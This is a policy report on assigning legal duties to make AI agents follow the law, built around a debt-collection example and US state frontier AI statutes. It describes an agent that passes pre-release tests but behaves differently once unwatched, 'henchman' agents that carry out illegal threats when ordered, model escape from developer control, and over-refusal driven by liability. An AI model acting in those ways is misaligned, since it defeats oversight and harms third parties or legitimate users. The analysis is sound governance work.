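# Who should be bound to make AI agents obey the law: model providers, deployers or agent platforms

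## What a law-following duty is, and whom it could bind

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service, with little human involvement in each step. A law-following duty is a legal duty to ensure that such an agent refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Several legal scholars have proposed that legislatures create such duties, because people already commit many crimes and civil wrongs through computers, and agents can increasingly do the same.

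The duty has to fall on some person or company, and several companies are usually involved in producing an agent. One trains the underlying model, another builds an agent on it, a third may host that agent, and a fourth uses it in its own business. A legislature could bind any of these companies or divide the duty among them by role. Each controls a different part of what the agent does and has different facts about the people the agent deals with, so the choice affects how many violations the duty would prevent as well as who pays for them.

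### The law-following AI proposal

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, develops the idea at length. It starts from the relation between a principal, who gives instructions, and an agent, which carries them out. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal only within the bounds of the law. It refuses illegal orders, and it refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The article contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but breaks the law when that serves its principal. If the principal is liable for the agent's wrongs, a capable henchman has a reason to avoid those that victims can easily detect and trace, but it may still commit those that nobody is likely to notice. This is one reason the authors do not think liability for the principal is enough on its own.

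The article calls for less than complete obedience. It gives the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) priority over niche regulation, and leaves open the possibility of letting an agent take some legal risks. It focuses on future systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, but it says a statute would probably need a less demanding definition of an AI agent. The definition given above covers agents that businesses already run.

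In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) are also unsure where the duty should apply. Their case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, since immunities shield governments and officials from many lawsuits. They did not go so far as to say that the law should forbid private principals to use agents that would break the law for them, because law enforcement and civil suits can probably address much of the problem. A mandate for commercial agents would therefore go beyond what two of the idea's main proponents have endorsed. The question of whom to bind still arises in both settings, because a government agency that buys an agent may depend on the same chain of suppliers as a private firm.

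### Building, testing and answering

Discussions of the proposal often conflate three duties that could fall on different companies. A duty to build requires a company to design the agent to obey the law. A duty to test and disclose requires a company to measure how well the agent obeys and report the result. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, for example, that developers might have to reveal which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. A duty to answer requires a company to pay damages or a penalty when an agent breaks the law.

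A company can meet one of these obligations and breach another. A developer that publishes honest test results showing that its agent breaks the law in a tenth of trials has met a duty to disclose, but may well have breached a duty to build a law-following agent. If the law imposes liability without fault, a developer might take every sensible precaution and still have to pay for a violation.

O'Keefe and colleagues focus on an agent's general disposition to follow the law. They expect even a law-following agent to break the law occasionally, and they treat liability for those violations as a separate question. The duties they discuss apply to people who develop, possess, deploy or use an agent that is not law-following. They offer one sample rule for each activity.

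| Activity | Sample rule, in substance | Standard of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Developing an agent | The developer must take reasonable care to ensure that the agent is law-following | Negligence |
| Possessing an agent | Nobody may knowingly possess an agent that is not law-following, apart from listed exceptions | Knowledge |
| Deploying an agent, in the sense of making it available to others | Whoever deploys an agent is liable if it is not law-following | None (strict liability) |
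| Using an agent | Whoever knowingly uses an agent that is not law-following is liable | Knowledge |

These pairings are only examples, and a legislature could just as well impose strict liability on developers or reasonable care on users. Under a reasonable-care rule, a developer that trained and tested its agent properly is not liable even if the agent turns out to be lawless. Strict liability would make that developer liable despite its care. A knowledge standard protects a business that did not know its agent was lawless, so it gives the business little reason to find out. Requiring someone else, such as the developer, to test the agent and disclose the results would partly fix this, since a user could hardly claim not to know about a failure rate that the developer had published.

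Possession is the least familiar of the four activities. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest it could mean holding the agent's model weights, the trained parameters that determine how the model responds. The rule would then cover someone who keeps a copy of a lawless agent but never runs it.

### Enforcement before and after a violation

A company must meet an ex ante duty before anyone uses the agent. Ex post liability applies after the agent has broken the law. The law can use both, as it does for driving, where the state licenses drivers and courts award damages after accidents.

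A law-following duty could be enforced after the fact in several ways. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts might treat developing or using a henchman as negligence in itself. A legislature could make developers liable when an agent that is not law-following causes harm by violating a legal duty, or could authorise civil penalties even where nobody suffers a loss. But lawless behaviour may be hard to detect, a victim may struggle to prove what caused the harm, and a company without assets cannot pay.

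Scholars disagree about how serious these weaknesses are. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants at the workshop, held in Cambridge in August 2025, thought rules modelled on an employer's or a corporation's liability could give private companies adequate incentives. Others pointed to insurance. If an insurer pays the claims, liability improves conduct only where the insurer can price the risk or make its customers reduce it, and insurers seem not to have managed this in cybersecurity.

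An ex ante rule might require a company to show that its agent reaches a minimum score on a law-following test before releasing it. O'Keefe and colleagues think such rules suit developers better than ordinary users, because developers are few and can more easily absorb the cost of compliance. They also warn that a badly designed approval regime could seriously restrict innovation and personal liberty. For private companies, they consider lighter rules, such as disclosure.

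Tests before release may not show how an agent will behave afterwards. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, cites experiments in which capable models recognised that researchers were evaluating them and changed their behaviour to pass. She calls the danger "performative compliance", meaning that an agent obeys the law during the test but behaves differently once oversight weakens. She therefore wants monitoring after release as well. This widens the question of whom to bind, because the company that can test a model in a laboratory may not be able to watch the agent at work.

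### The chain of companies, and three meanings of "deploy"

In a hypothetical example, a debt collector in the United States uses an AI agent to write to people who owe its clients money. A start-up built the agent and sells it under its own name. The agent runs on a platform that supplies its memory, permissions, email tool and logs. Its text comes from a large language model that another company trained.

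The company that trained the model is the model provider, which US statutes usually call the developer. The start-up is the agent provider, which EU law would call the provider of an AI system. The service that hosts the agent is an agent platform. The debt collector is the deployer, a business or public body that uses an agent under its own authority. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for instance, trains models and sells ChatGPT, which runs on them.

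The chain extends further in both directions. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, divide the AI industry into seven stages that a legislature could target: chip makers, cloud computing companies, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms and end users. Their enabling platforms are the marketplaces, gig-work sites and social networks through which an AI system's output reaches the outside world. Agents act on these large online platforms, whereas the agent platform in the example supplies the agent's own machinery. Many companies in the chain already have duties of some kind. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the task as making these fragmented, role-based duties work across the whole supply chain, rather than creating accountability from scratch.

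The word "deploy" is confusing here because it has three meanings in the literature. O'Keefe and colleagues use it to mean, roughly, making an agent available for others to use. The deployer is often the developer, but one person could build an agent and give it to someone else to deploy. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Curl and Rozenshtein use "application deployers" to mean companies that turn a model, their own or someone else's, into a product or service. They class businesses that only use the product as end users.

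Suppose a statute made every deployer strictly liable for an agent that is not law-following. Under the EU meaning of "deployer", the statute would bind the debt collector. Under Curl and Rozenshtein's meaning, it would bind the start-up. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' meaning, it would bind the start-up, and perhaps the platform if the platform offers the agent to its customers, but not the debt collector. Two people can therefore agree that "deployers" should bear the duty and have different companies in mind. This report uses the EU meaning from here on.

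"Developing" is ambiguous too, though less so. The model provider and the start-up both arguably developed the collector's agent, so a legislature that adopted the reasonable-care rule would have to say whether it meant the provider, the start-up or both.

### Duties on the agent itself

All of these rules assume that an AI agent can break the law, which is currently doubtful because the law imposes duties on persons and an AI agent is not a person. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan compare demanding that AIs follow the law to demanding that cows or rocks follow it, since no law applies to them. *Superintelligence and Law*, a 2026 paper, notes that agents' conduct will in practice comply with the law or violate it whatever their status, but a court still needs a way to rule that an agent's conduct violated the law.

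O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating the agent as a "legal actor". An entity is a legal actor if the law attributes actions to the entity itself and imposes duties on it, even if it has no rights. The law already does the reverse with young children, whom it protects without holding them to an adult's duties. To answer the objection that an AI system is only a tool, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a knife that could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its own blade. They argue that it would seem reasonable to require the knife to do so.

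A more modest alternative is for courts to ask whether a human who did what the agent did would have broken the law and, if so, to treat the agent's act as if it were a violation. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, grants that this fiction is easier to adopt and closer to ordinary speech. But he expects it to become strained as agents do things no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, and it cannot work for laws that apply only to AI. He also argues that actual duties would provide a basis for liability like an employer's for an employee's torts, since a tort requires the breach of a duty. This argument is weaker because, as he acknowledges, courts could extend the fiction to that setting too.

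A recurring objection at the Cambridge workshop was that describing the agent as a legal actor obscures matters and may deflect attention from the companies that develop AI systems. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and they argue that developers and principals create and direct a new type of actor and should have their own obligation to ensure that it follows the law. That answer works only if a legislature also imposes that obligation on developers and principals, because a statute that placed duties only on the agent would make the objection valid.

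Some participants objected that giving agents duties without any rights would be unworkable, because a fair trial of an agent might require rights to counsel and to appeal. The proceedings largely accept this, but say an agent could manage with far fewer rights than most legal persons have.

Even a workable version would need people behind it. An agent has no money unless someone gives it some, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan observe that nobody can meaningfully punish an AI henchman. Hernandez Delgado's precedents include Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts (a form of pooled investment), which bear duties and can be sued without being legal persons. But each has its own assets and a manager, trustee or administrator who runs it under official supervision. For agents to follow this model, the law would have to require some company to provide the assets and act as manager.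 *Law at the Speed of AI*, also from 2026, argues more broadly that without a mechanism tying an agent to a legal principal, the harm it does cannot be attributed to any clearly identifiable legal person. Treating the agent as a legal actor can let a court find that a violation has occurred, but it does not settle which company had to prevent it.

### Three violations in one example

The *Fair Debt Collection Practices Act* of 1977 is the main federal statute on the debt collector's conduct. It binds "debt collectors", mainly businesses whose principal purpose is to collect debts and anyone who regularly collects, "directly or indirectly", debts owed to another. The collector in the example clearly qualifies. Three versions of the example show how a violation can arise in different ways.

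In case A, the collector lawfully instructs the agent to seek payment, and the agent falsely tells a debtor that she will go to jail if she does not pay. The threat is illegal under section 807 of the Act, which prohibits a collector from claiming that nonpayment will lead to arrest unless the arrest would be lawful and the collector or creditor intends to pursue it. The section also prohibits threats of action that the collector cannot legally take. The Act does not mention AI, but a message that a collector's own system sends in the course of its business is hard to attribute to anyone else.

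The debtor could recover her actual losses, up to $1,000 in additional damages, and her legal costs. The collector has a defence if it shows that the violation was unintentional and resulted from a genuine error despite procedures "reasonably adapted" to avoid such errors. A collector that had tested the agent and checked its messages might succeed with that defence, and the debtor would then have to seek compensation from the agent platform or model provider.

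She might not find anyone liable there. One could argue that the start-up collects debts "indirectly" and regularly, since its product negotiates with debtors for many clients. The argument is weaker for the platform and weaker still for the model provider. The Act's one rule for suppliers, section 812, makes it unlawful to design, compile and furnish a form knowing that it will be used to make a consumer falsely believe that someone other than the creditor is taking part in the collection. A supplier who breaks this rule is liable as a collector would be, which is a precedent for binding a company that only supplies the means. But the rule covers only one kind of deception and requires knowledge, which a start-up lacks if its agent unexpectedly invents a threat of arrest. A law-following duty on the start-up or the model provider would fill this gap.

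In case B, a debtor has written to the collector asking it to stop contacting him. The letter is in the collector's files, where the agent cannot see it, and the agent sends him a polite and accurate reminder. Section 805(c) requires a collector that receives such a request to stop communicating about the debt, except to confirm that it is ending its efforts or to give notice of certain remedies. A request by post takes effect on receipt, so the reminder breaks the law. Nothing in its wording is illegal, and even the most scrupulously law-following model would have sent it, because only the collector had the letter. The start-up could have designed the agent to check a list of stop requests before each message, but the list would work only if the collector kept it up to date. Whether the collector can claim a genuine error would depend on what it had done to get such letters into the system.

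In case C the collector orders the agent to threaten debtors with arrest, and the agent complies. The same parts of section 807 apply as in case A, but the collector can no longer plead unintentional error. The law already forbids what the collector did, so the problem is deterrence. An agent can send threats to thousands of people in a day, but the Act's additional damages grow slowly with the number of victims. In a class action, the additional damages for everyone except the named plaintiffs are capped at $500,000 or 1 per cent of the collector's net worth, whichever is less. For a firm worth $5 million the cap is $50,000, on top of actual losses and legal costs.

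A law-following duty on the collector would only repeat a prohibition that the collector has chosen to ignore. An agent that refused the order would stop the threats, but a business that wants to make threats has no reason to buy such an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that there may be a market for henchmen by default. To make a difference in case C, the duty has to bind a company that supplies the collector.

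## The case for binding the model provider, and what US state laws ask of it

Binding the model provider is the most direct way to reach a supplier in case C. To sell collectors an agent that makes threats, a start-up needs a model that will write them. If every model it can license refuses, the start-up must train its own or find a provider the duty doesn't cover, and either is harder than rewriting the agent's instructions.

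### Few companies, and control over training

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that five to ten US firms build frontier AI systems, the most capable of their time, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Dean Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a co-author of *Law-Following AI*. A regulator can learn how ten firms train and test their models, but it could not study every business that uses an agent as closely. Firms that spend this much can also absorb compliance costs, as O'Keefe and colleagues argued of developers in general.

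When many deployers build agents on the same few models, binding the providers could avoid repeated testing. Suppose it costs $50,000 to test a model against the federal debt collection statute, and 1,000 collectors use agents built on five models. Testing the five models costs $250,000, while requiring each collector to run the same tests costs $50 million. This comparison overstates the savings, since each collector would still have to check how its own files and instructions affect the agent. But much of the work would be the same for every collector, and the provider could do that part once.

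Providers also control training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of the most worrying traits of advanced models, such as a tendency to deceive, arise during training, and that users can seldom detect them or deal with them competently. Sometimes the users are the potential victims, and it would make little sense to require them to prevent an AI system from defrauding them. The same reasoning applies to case A, where the agent invents a threat of arrest. The collector may discover this tendency only after a debtor complains, but the provider can look for it before release and train against it. A later section examines the evidence on how far training determines an agent's conduct.

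Until recently, such a duty would have been hard to meet. Earlier legal scholars assumed that engineers would have to translate statutes into computer code a few rules at a time, which suits a narrow product better than a general model. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language and can search for statutes and cases. They expect future agents to track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. A provider could therefore train a model to have a general disposition to obey the law, without listing every rule in advance.

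A correction to a model reaches every product built on it, but so does a mistake. If a provider makes its model so cautious that it refuses to write lawful payment reminders, every debt collector's agent built on it stops writing them. One of Curl and Rozenshtein's principles of policy design is that interventions further upstream are blunter. They also warn that strict content rules or unclear liability could make language models refuse complex or sensitive requests, and they cite a benchmark on which models sometimes refused plainly safe prompts because the prompts mentioned a sensitive subject. A law that penalises providers for illegal output but never for needless refusals would push them towards refusing too much.

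### Regulating the developer as an entity

A legislature that wants to bind model providers has to define them. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour applying a frontier AI statute based on the characteristics of the company that develops a model, rather than the model's properties or uses. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The sum is illustrative, and the threshold could instead be based on spending on computing power.

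Ball and Ramakrishnan object to the usual trigger for model-based rules, which is the amount of computation used in training, commonly set at 10^26 arithmetic operations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computation when a user asks a question, and a smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Training computation is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, a training run that failed and had to restart, or a model's continued learning after release. States could answer differently, so one state's law could cover a model that another's does not.

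Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules based on use have the opposite fault of burdening too many people. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect a consumer's access to services or jobs. They read its definitions as broad enough to cover a firm that advertises a job on social media, since the site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

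The entity approach is attractive for a law-following duty because an agent's obedience may depend on the software around the model, on several models working together, or on how closely the developer monitors its own systems. A statute that regulates the developer's activities as a whole can cover all of these without defining where one model ends and the next begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks, which the law regulates largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. The law regulates drugs product by product, because once a drug has left the factory, nothing the manufacturer does normally makes it more dangerous.

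This paper does not propose a law-following duty, and it leaves the content of regulation open, from disclosure rules to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants. It also addresses the worry that a company might split itself up to stay under the threshold, arguing that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in corporate, labour and banking law, and that evasion by one of a handful of famous firms would be easy to spot.

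Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the approach may cover too few companies if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer for how to regulate those models. The gap is wider for a law-following duty, because a cheap model that could not help anyone build a biological weapon can still tell a debtor that she will go to jail. A threshold designed to find catastrophic risk is therefore poorly suited to finding the models that agents use to commit ordinary violations. Model development may also become less concentrated. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators had an advantage when companies improved their models mainly by enlarging the initial training run. That took scarce chips and energy, so officials could see who was building what and roughly predict the result. Both are harder when gains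 come from other methods.

### What providers already tell their models about the law

Leading providers already give their models instructions about the law. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, contains a rule headed "Comply with applicable laws". In the versions published in 2025, the rule bars the assistant from producing illegal content or taking illegal actions itself. Under those versions, businesses that build on the models cannot switch the rule off.

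Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats the subject more loosely. It lists the rule of law among many values that Claude should weigh when a request might cause harm. It also directs Claude to refuse to help a business take clearly illegal action against its users, such as violating consumer protection law. Its short list of absolute prohibitions covers extreme cases, such as help with weapons capable of mass casualties, and does not include lawbreaking in general.

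In case C, the model should refuse to send the threats under OpenAI's rule, because sending them is illegal. Anthropic's rule about users applies less clearly, because a debtor who only receives the agent's messages is arguably not a user. Claude would probably still refuse, but its reason would be that the threats are dishonest and harmful.

O'Keefe and colleagues infer from such instructions that the companies regard law-following agents as a reasonable goal. This helps the case for binding providers, because a statute would require them to do reliably what they already say they are trying to do. The documents are a weaker substitute for a statute, because they describe what a company wants from its models without giving failure rates, and the company can rewrite them whenever it likes. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation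 (ARI), charges that over two years each of the three leading developers retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them, and that no outside standard prevented it. The charge concerns safety frameworks, but a promise about law-following would be just as easy to withdraw.

As a partial remedy, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a statute that would require a covered developer to publish an up-to-date specification for every model or system it offers to the public. The developer could write one document for all its models or several for different ones. No state has passed such a law, although three have passed laws that require the largest providers to publish other things.

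### Three state statutes

California legislated first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after reaching a deal with legislators to change it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026, she signed the resulting amendment, which replaced the Act's contents with provisions close to California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

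All three statutes define a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The start-up in the debt collection example would meet neither definition unless it had done training on that scale itself.

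| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Large developers; yearly review | Large developers; yearly review | Large developers; yearly review |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having grounds for a reasonable belief, that one occurred | Within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that one occurred |
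| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None required | None required | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who sues for it | Attorney General only | Attorney General; no private lawsuits | Attorney General only; no private lawsuits |
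| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement with the state about their ownership and contacts, and to pay part of the cost of administering the law. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard because the developers they cover operate nationwide.

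The central document is the framework, in which a developer describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of the developer's own internal use of its models. The developer must publish the framework and follow it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Computation and revenue decide who is covered, but much of what the statutes require concerns the company's conduct as a whole. They therefore amount to a hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan had called a sensible intermediate step.

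Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report includes, among other things, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

None of the three statutes requires a model to obey the law in general. They address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three kinds. The first is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the second is a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The third, which comes closest to a duty to follow the law, is a model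 acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

That last clause writes into law the fiction described in the previous section, which judges an agent's act as if a human had done it. California, New York and Illinois have shown that a legislature can apply criminal law to an AI system's conduct without making the system a legal person. But the clause covers only a few crimes and sets a very high threshold. Suppose the agent in case A frightened debtors into each paying $1,000 they did not owe, and a court regarded this as extortion or theft by false pretence. The loss would pass $1 billion only if more than a million debtors paid and a court accepted that their payments were all part of one incident.

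The penalties are modest too. For the smallest company that counts as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue. The fines in the table apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clauses do not mention them.

Illinois's audit adds a limited outside check. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and can see unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, so a developer could pass by writing an undemanding framework and following it. ARI argues more broadly that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

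### What a law-following duty would add

The smallest useful change would be to require large developers to state in their transparency reports which laws they instruct their agents to follow, which of those laws take priority, and how often the agents obeyed them in tests, broken down by area of law. O'Keefe and colleagues propose similar disclosures, which could be added to the reports the three statutes already require. Illinois requires the reports' risk summaries to be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare providers' law-following results, and auditors under the Illinois law could check whether developers had run the tests they described.

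The rate of failure matters because agents act so often. A model that breaks the debt collection statute in one message out of 1,000 may look reliable in a test, but collectors who together sent a million messages through it would produce about 1,000 violations. A developer could also choose easy tests, so the statute or a regulator would have to set minimum testing requirements. Results for deliberate orders, as in case C, should be separate from results for violations the agent commits unprompted, as in case A, because a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

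New York might be able to require some of this without a new statute. Section 1429 of the amended RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, lets the responsible office within the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting or publication rules that would promote safety and transparency. But the rules must be consistent with the Act's purpose, and a developer could argue that this purpose is to prevent catastrophes, which its model's record on debt collection has nothing to do with. The rules would be easier to defend if the office began with the crimes already named in the definition of catastrophic risk, and asked developers how reliably their models refuse to commit extortion or theft on any scale.

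Disclosure would still leave the developer free to release a model with poor results. A duty to build law-following agents would need a further clause that required reasonable care or set a minimum score. The existing rule that a developer must comply with its own framework would not be enough, because the statutes define a framework as a set of protocols about catastrophic risk. If a developer also promised in its framework that its models would obey consumer law, that promise might not be enforceable under the statutes. The ban on false statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, so an exaggerated claim about law-following would have to be challenged under another law, such as the general rules on deceptive advertising.

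A legislature would also have to reconsider whom the statutes cover. The $500 million revenue threshold spares small companies, and California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening companies that are not at the frontier of AI development. They added that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that further legislation may then be needed. It is already needed for ordinary violations, because a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations can write an illegal letter. A legislature could apply a light disclosure duty to any company that supplies a general-purpose model for use in agents, and keep audits and a duty of care for the largest. A later section covers how these thresholds could be enforced against foreign developers.

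### Two duties of care that did not survive

Legislators have twice gone beyond requiring disclosure, but neither attempt took effect. California's SB 1047, from 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million. Its final form, as Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The Attorney General could have sought damages if a breach caused such harm. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53 is its milder successor, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes.

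SB 1047 would have covered no more everyday lawbreaking than SB 53 does, but it was much closer in form to a law-following duty because developers would have had to meet a standard they did not write themselves. SB 53 retains some of this idea in its preamble, which states that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but its operative sections impose no such duty.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, instead required both developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and called for annual impact assessments. The Act was narrower than a law-following duty because it dealt only with discrimination, but within that field it covered harm to a single job applicant or borrower as well as catastrophes. It also accounted for the fact that either the developer or the deployer can cause the discrimination.

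The Act never took effect. On 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to start, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new bill, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" in an interview for CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the replacement drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. It keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping for companies that build or use automated tools in consequential decisions about consumers, and the Attorney General can seek up to $20,000 per violation. DWT's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says the new law starts on 1 January 2027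 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it.

These two examples suggest that a legislature is more likely to accept a law-following duty that begins with disclosure. They do not prove that a duty of care is politically impossible, because the bills had different opponents and different faults, and critics of SB 1047 objected to its computing threshold as well as its liability rules. Colorado's Act dealt only with discrimination and still failed, which suggests that limiting a duty of care to a narrow subject does not make it easy to keep.

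### Federal bills and the threat to state law

The federal government has tried to discourage state regulation without yet replacing it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois followed with SB 315 the next summer. Governor JB Pritzker said as he signed the Illinois bill that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

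By then the federal government was considering its own rules. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) describes a week in June that included a second executive order on advanced AI, a federal blueprint from OpenAI and a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Anthropic and Google have also published blueprints. ARI (2026) reported in August that the administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models using criteria it had not specified. Model providers are therefore already subject to a kind of federal control, but they have no stated standard to meet.

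Three later proposals would write such control into law. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, all three target the companies that develop advanced models and would let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

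The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a law-following duty, although it works through liability, without setting rules for how models are built. In case A, the false threat of arrest that nobody ordered looks like an unintended action against a third party, so the debtor might have a claim against the model provider as well as the collector. Case C is more doubtful because the collector intended the threats.

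None of the three bills has become law, and none would override stronger state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a later Act of Congress could still displace it. California and New York also allow a developer to satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved.

### The objection about general-purpose tools

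Many people would object that the maker of a general-purpose tool should not be held responsible for what strangers do with it. The manufacturer of a word processor is not liable for threatening letters people type with it. A model has far more uses than a word processor, and the provider did not choose the collector as a customer or write its instructions.

All three state statutes address this objection by excluding harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. The RAISE Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, goes much further. It would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published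 a safety protocol and a transparency report. This would protect a developer that trained its model carelessly, whereas the negligence rule that O'Keefe and colleagues offer as a template would hold it liable.

A model provider differs from the maker of a word processor in two ways. First, the model in case A invented the threat that made the message illegal, whereas a word processor only records what its user writes. Second, the manufacturer of an ordinary tool hands it over when it is sold, but many providers run their models on their own or rented computers and produce each response when the customer asks for it. In case C, the provider's equipment therefore generates every threat. This makes the provider more like the bank in Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison than the drug manufacturer. The second difference does not apply to an open-weight model, which a customer can run without the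 company that trained it.

The objection is much stronger where the illegality depends on facts outside the conversation. In case B, the reminder broke the law only because of a letter in the collector's files. Under the debt collection statute, whether a threat to sue is lawful can also depend on whether the collector intends to carry it out, and the model has only the collector's statement to go on. If providers were strictly liable for all such violations, they would have to insure against conduct they cannot observe or refuse whole categories of lawful business. How much a provider can see of a customer's use also affects the cost of prevention, which a later section compares across the chain.

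A duty of reasonable care avoids most of this difficulty. It would require the provider to train and test its models so that they refuse orders that are illegal given the facts they have, and do not come up with illegal methods themselves. This duty would cover the false threat in case A and the order in case C, but not the reminder in case B.

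## The case for binding the deployer

Case B is one of many violations that only the deployer is in a position to prevent. Other laws also depend on facts that a deployer has or can get, such as whether a customer has withdrawn consent or whether a debt has become too old to sue over.

The deployer also decides what the agent does. A debt collector can let its agent send reminders and leave any mention of lawsuits to its staff. It can also let the agent draft messages but not send them, so that an employee can stop an illegal threat before it goes out. A model provider sells the same model to thousands of businesses and makes none of these choices.

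One argument for making the collector bear the legal costs is fairness, since it keeps the profit from the agent's work. Another concerns incentives. If a collector had to pay for violations by its human staff but not by its agents, it could reduce its legal risk by replacing staff with agents, and some firms would automate for that reason alone.

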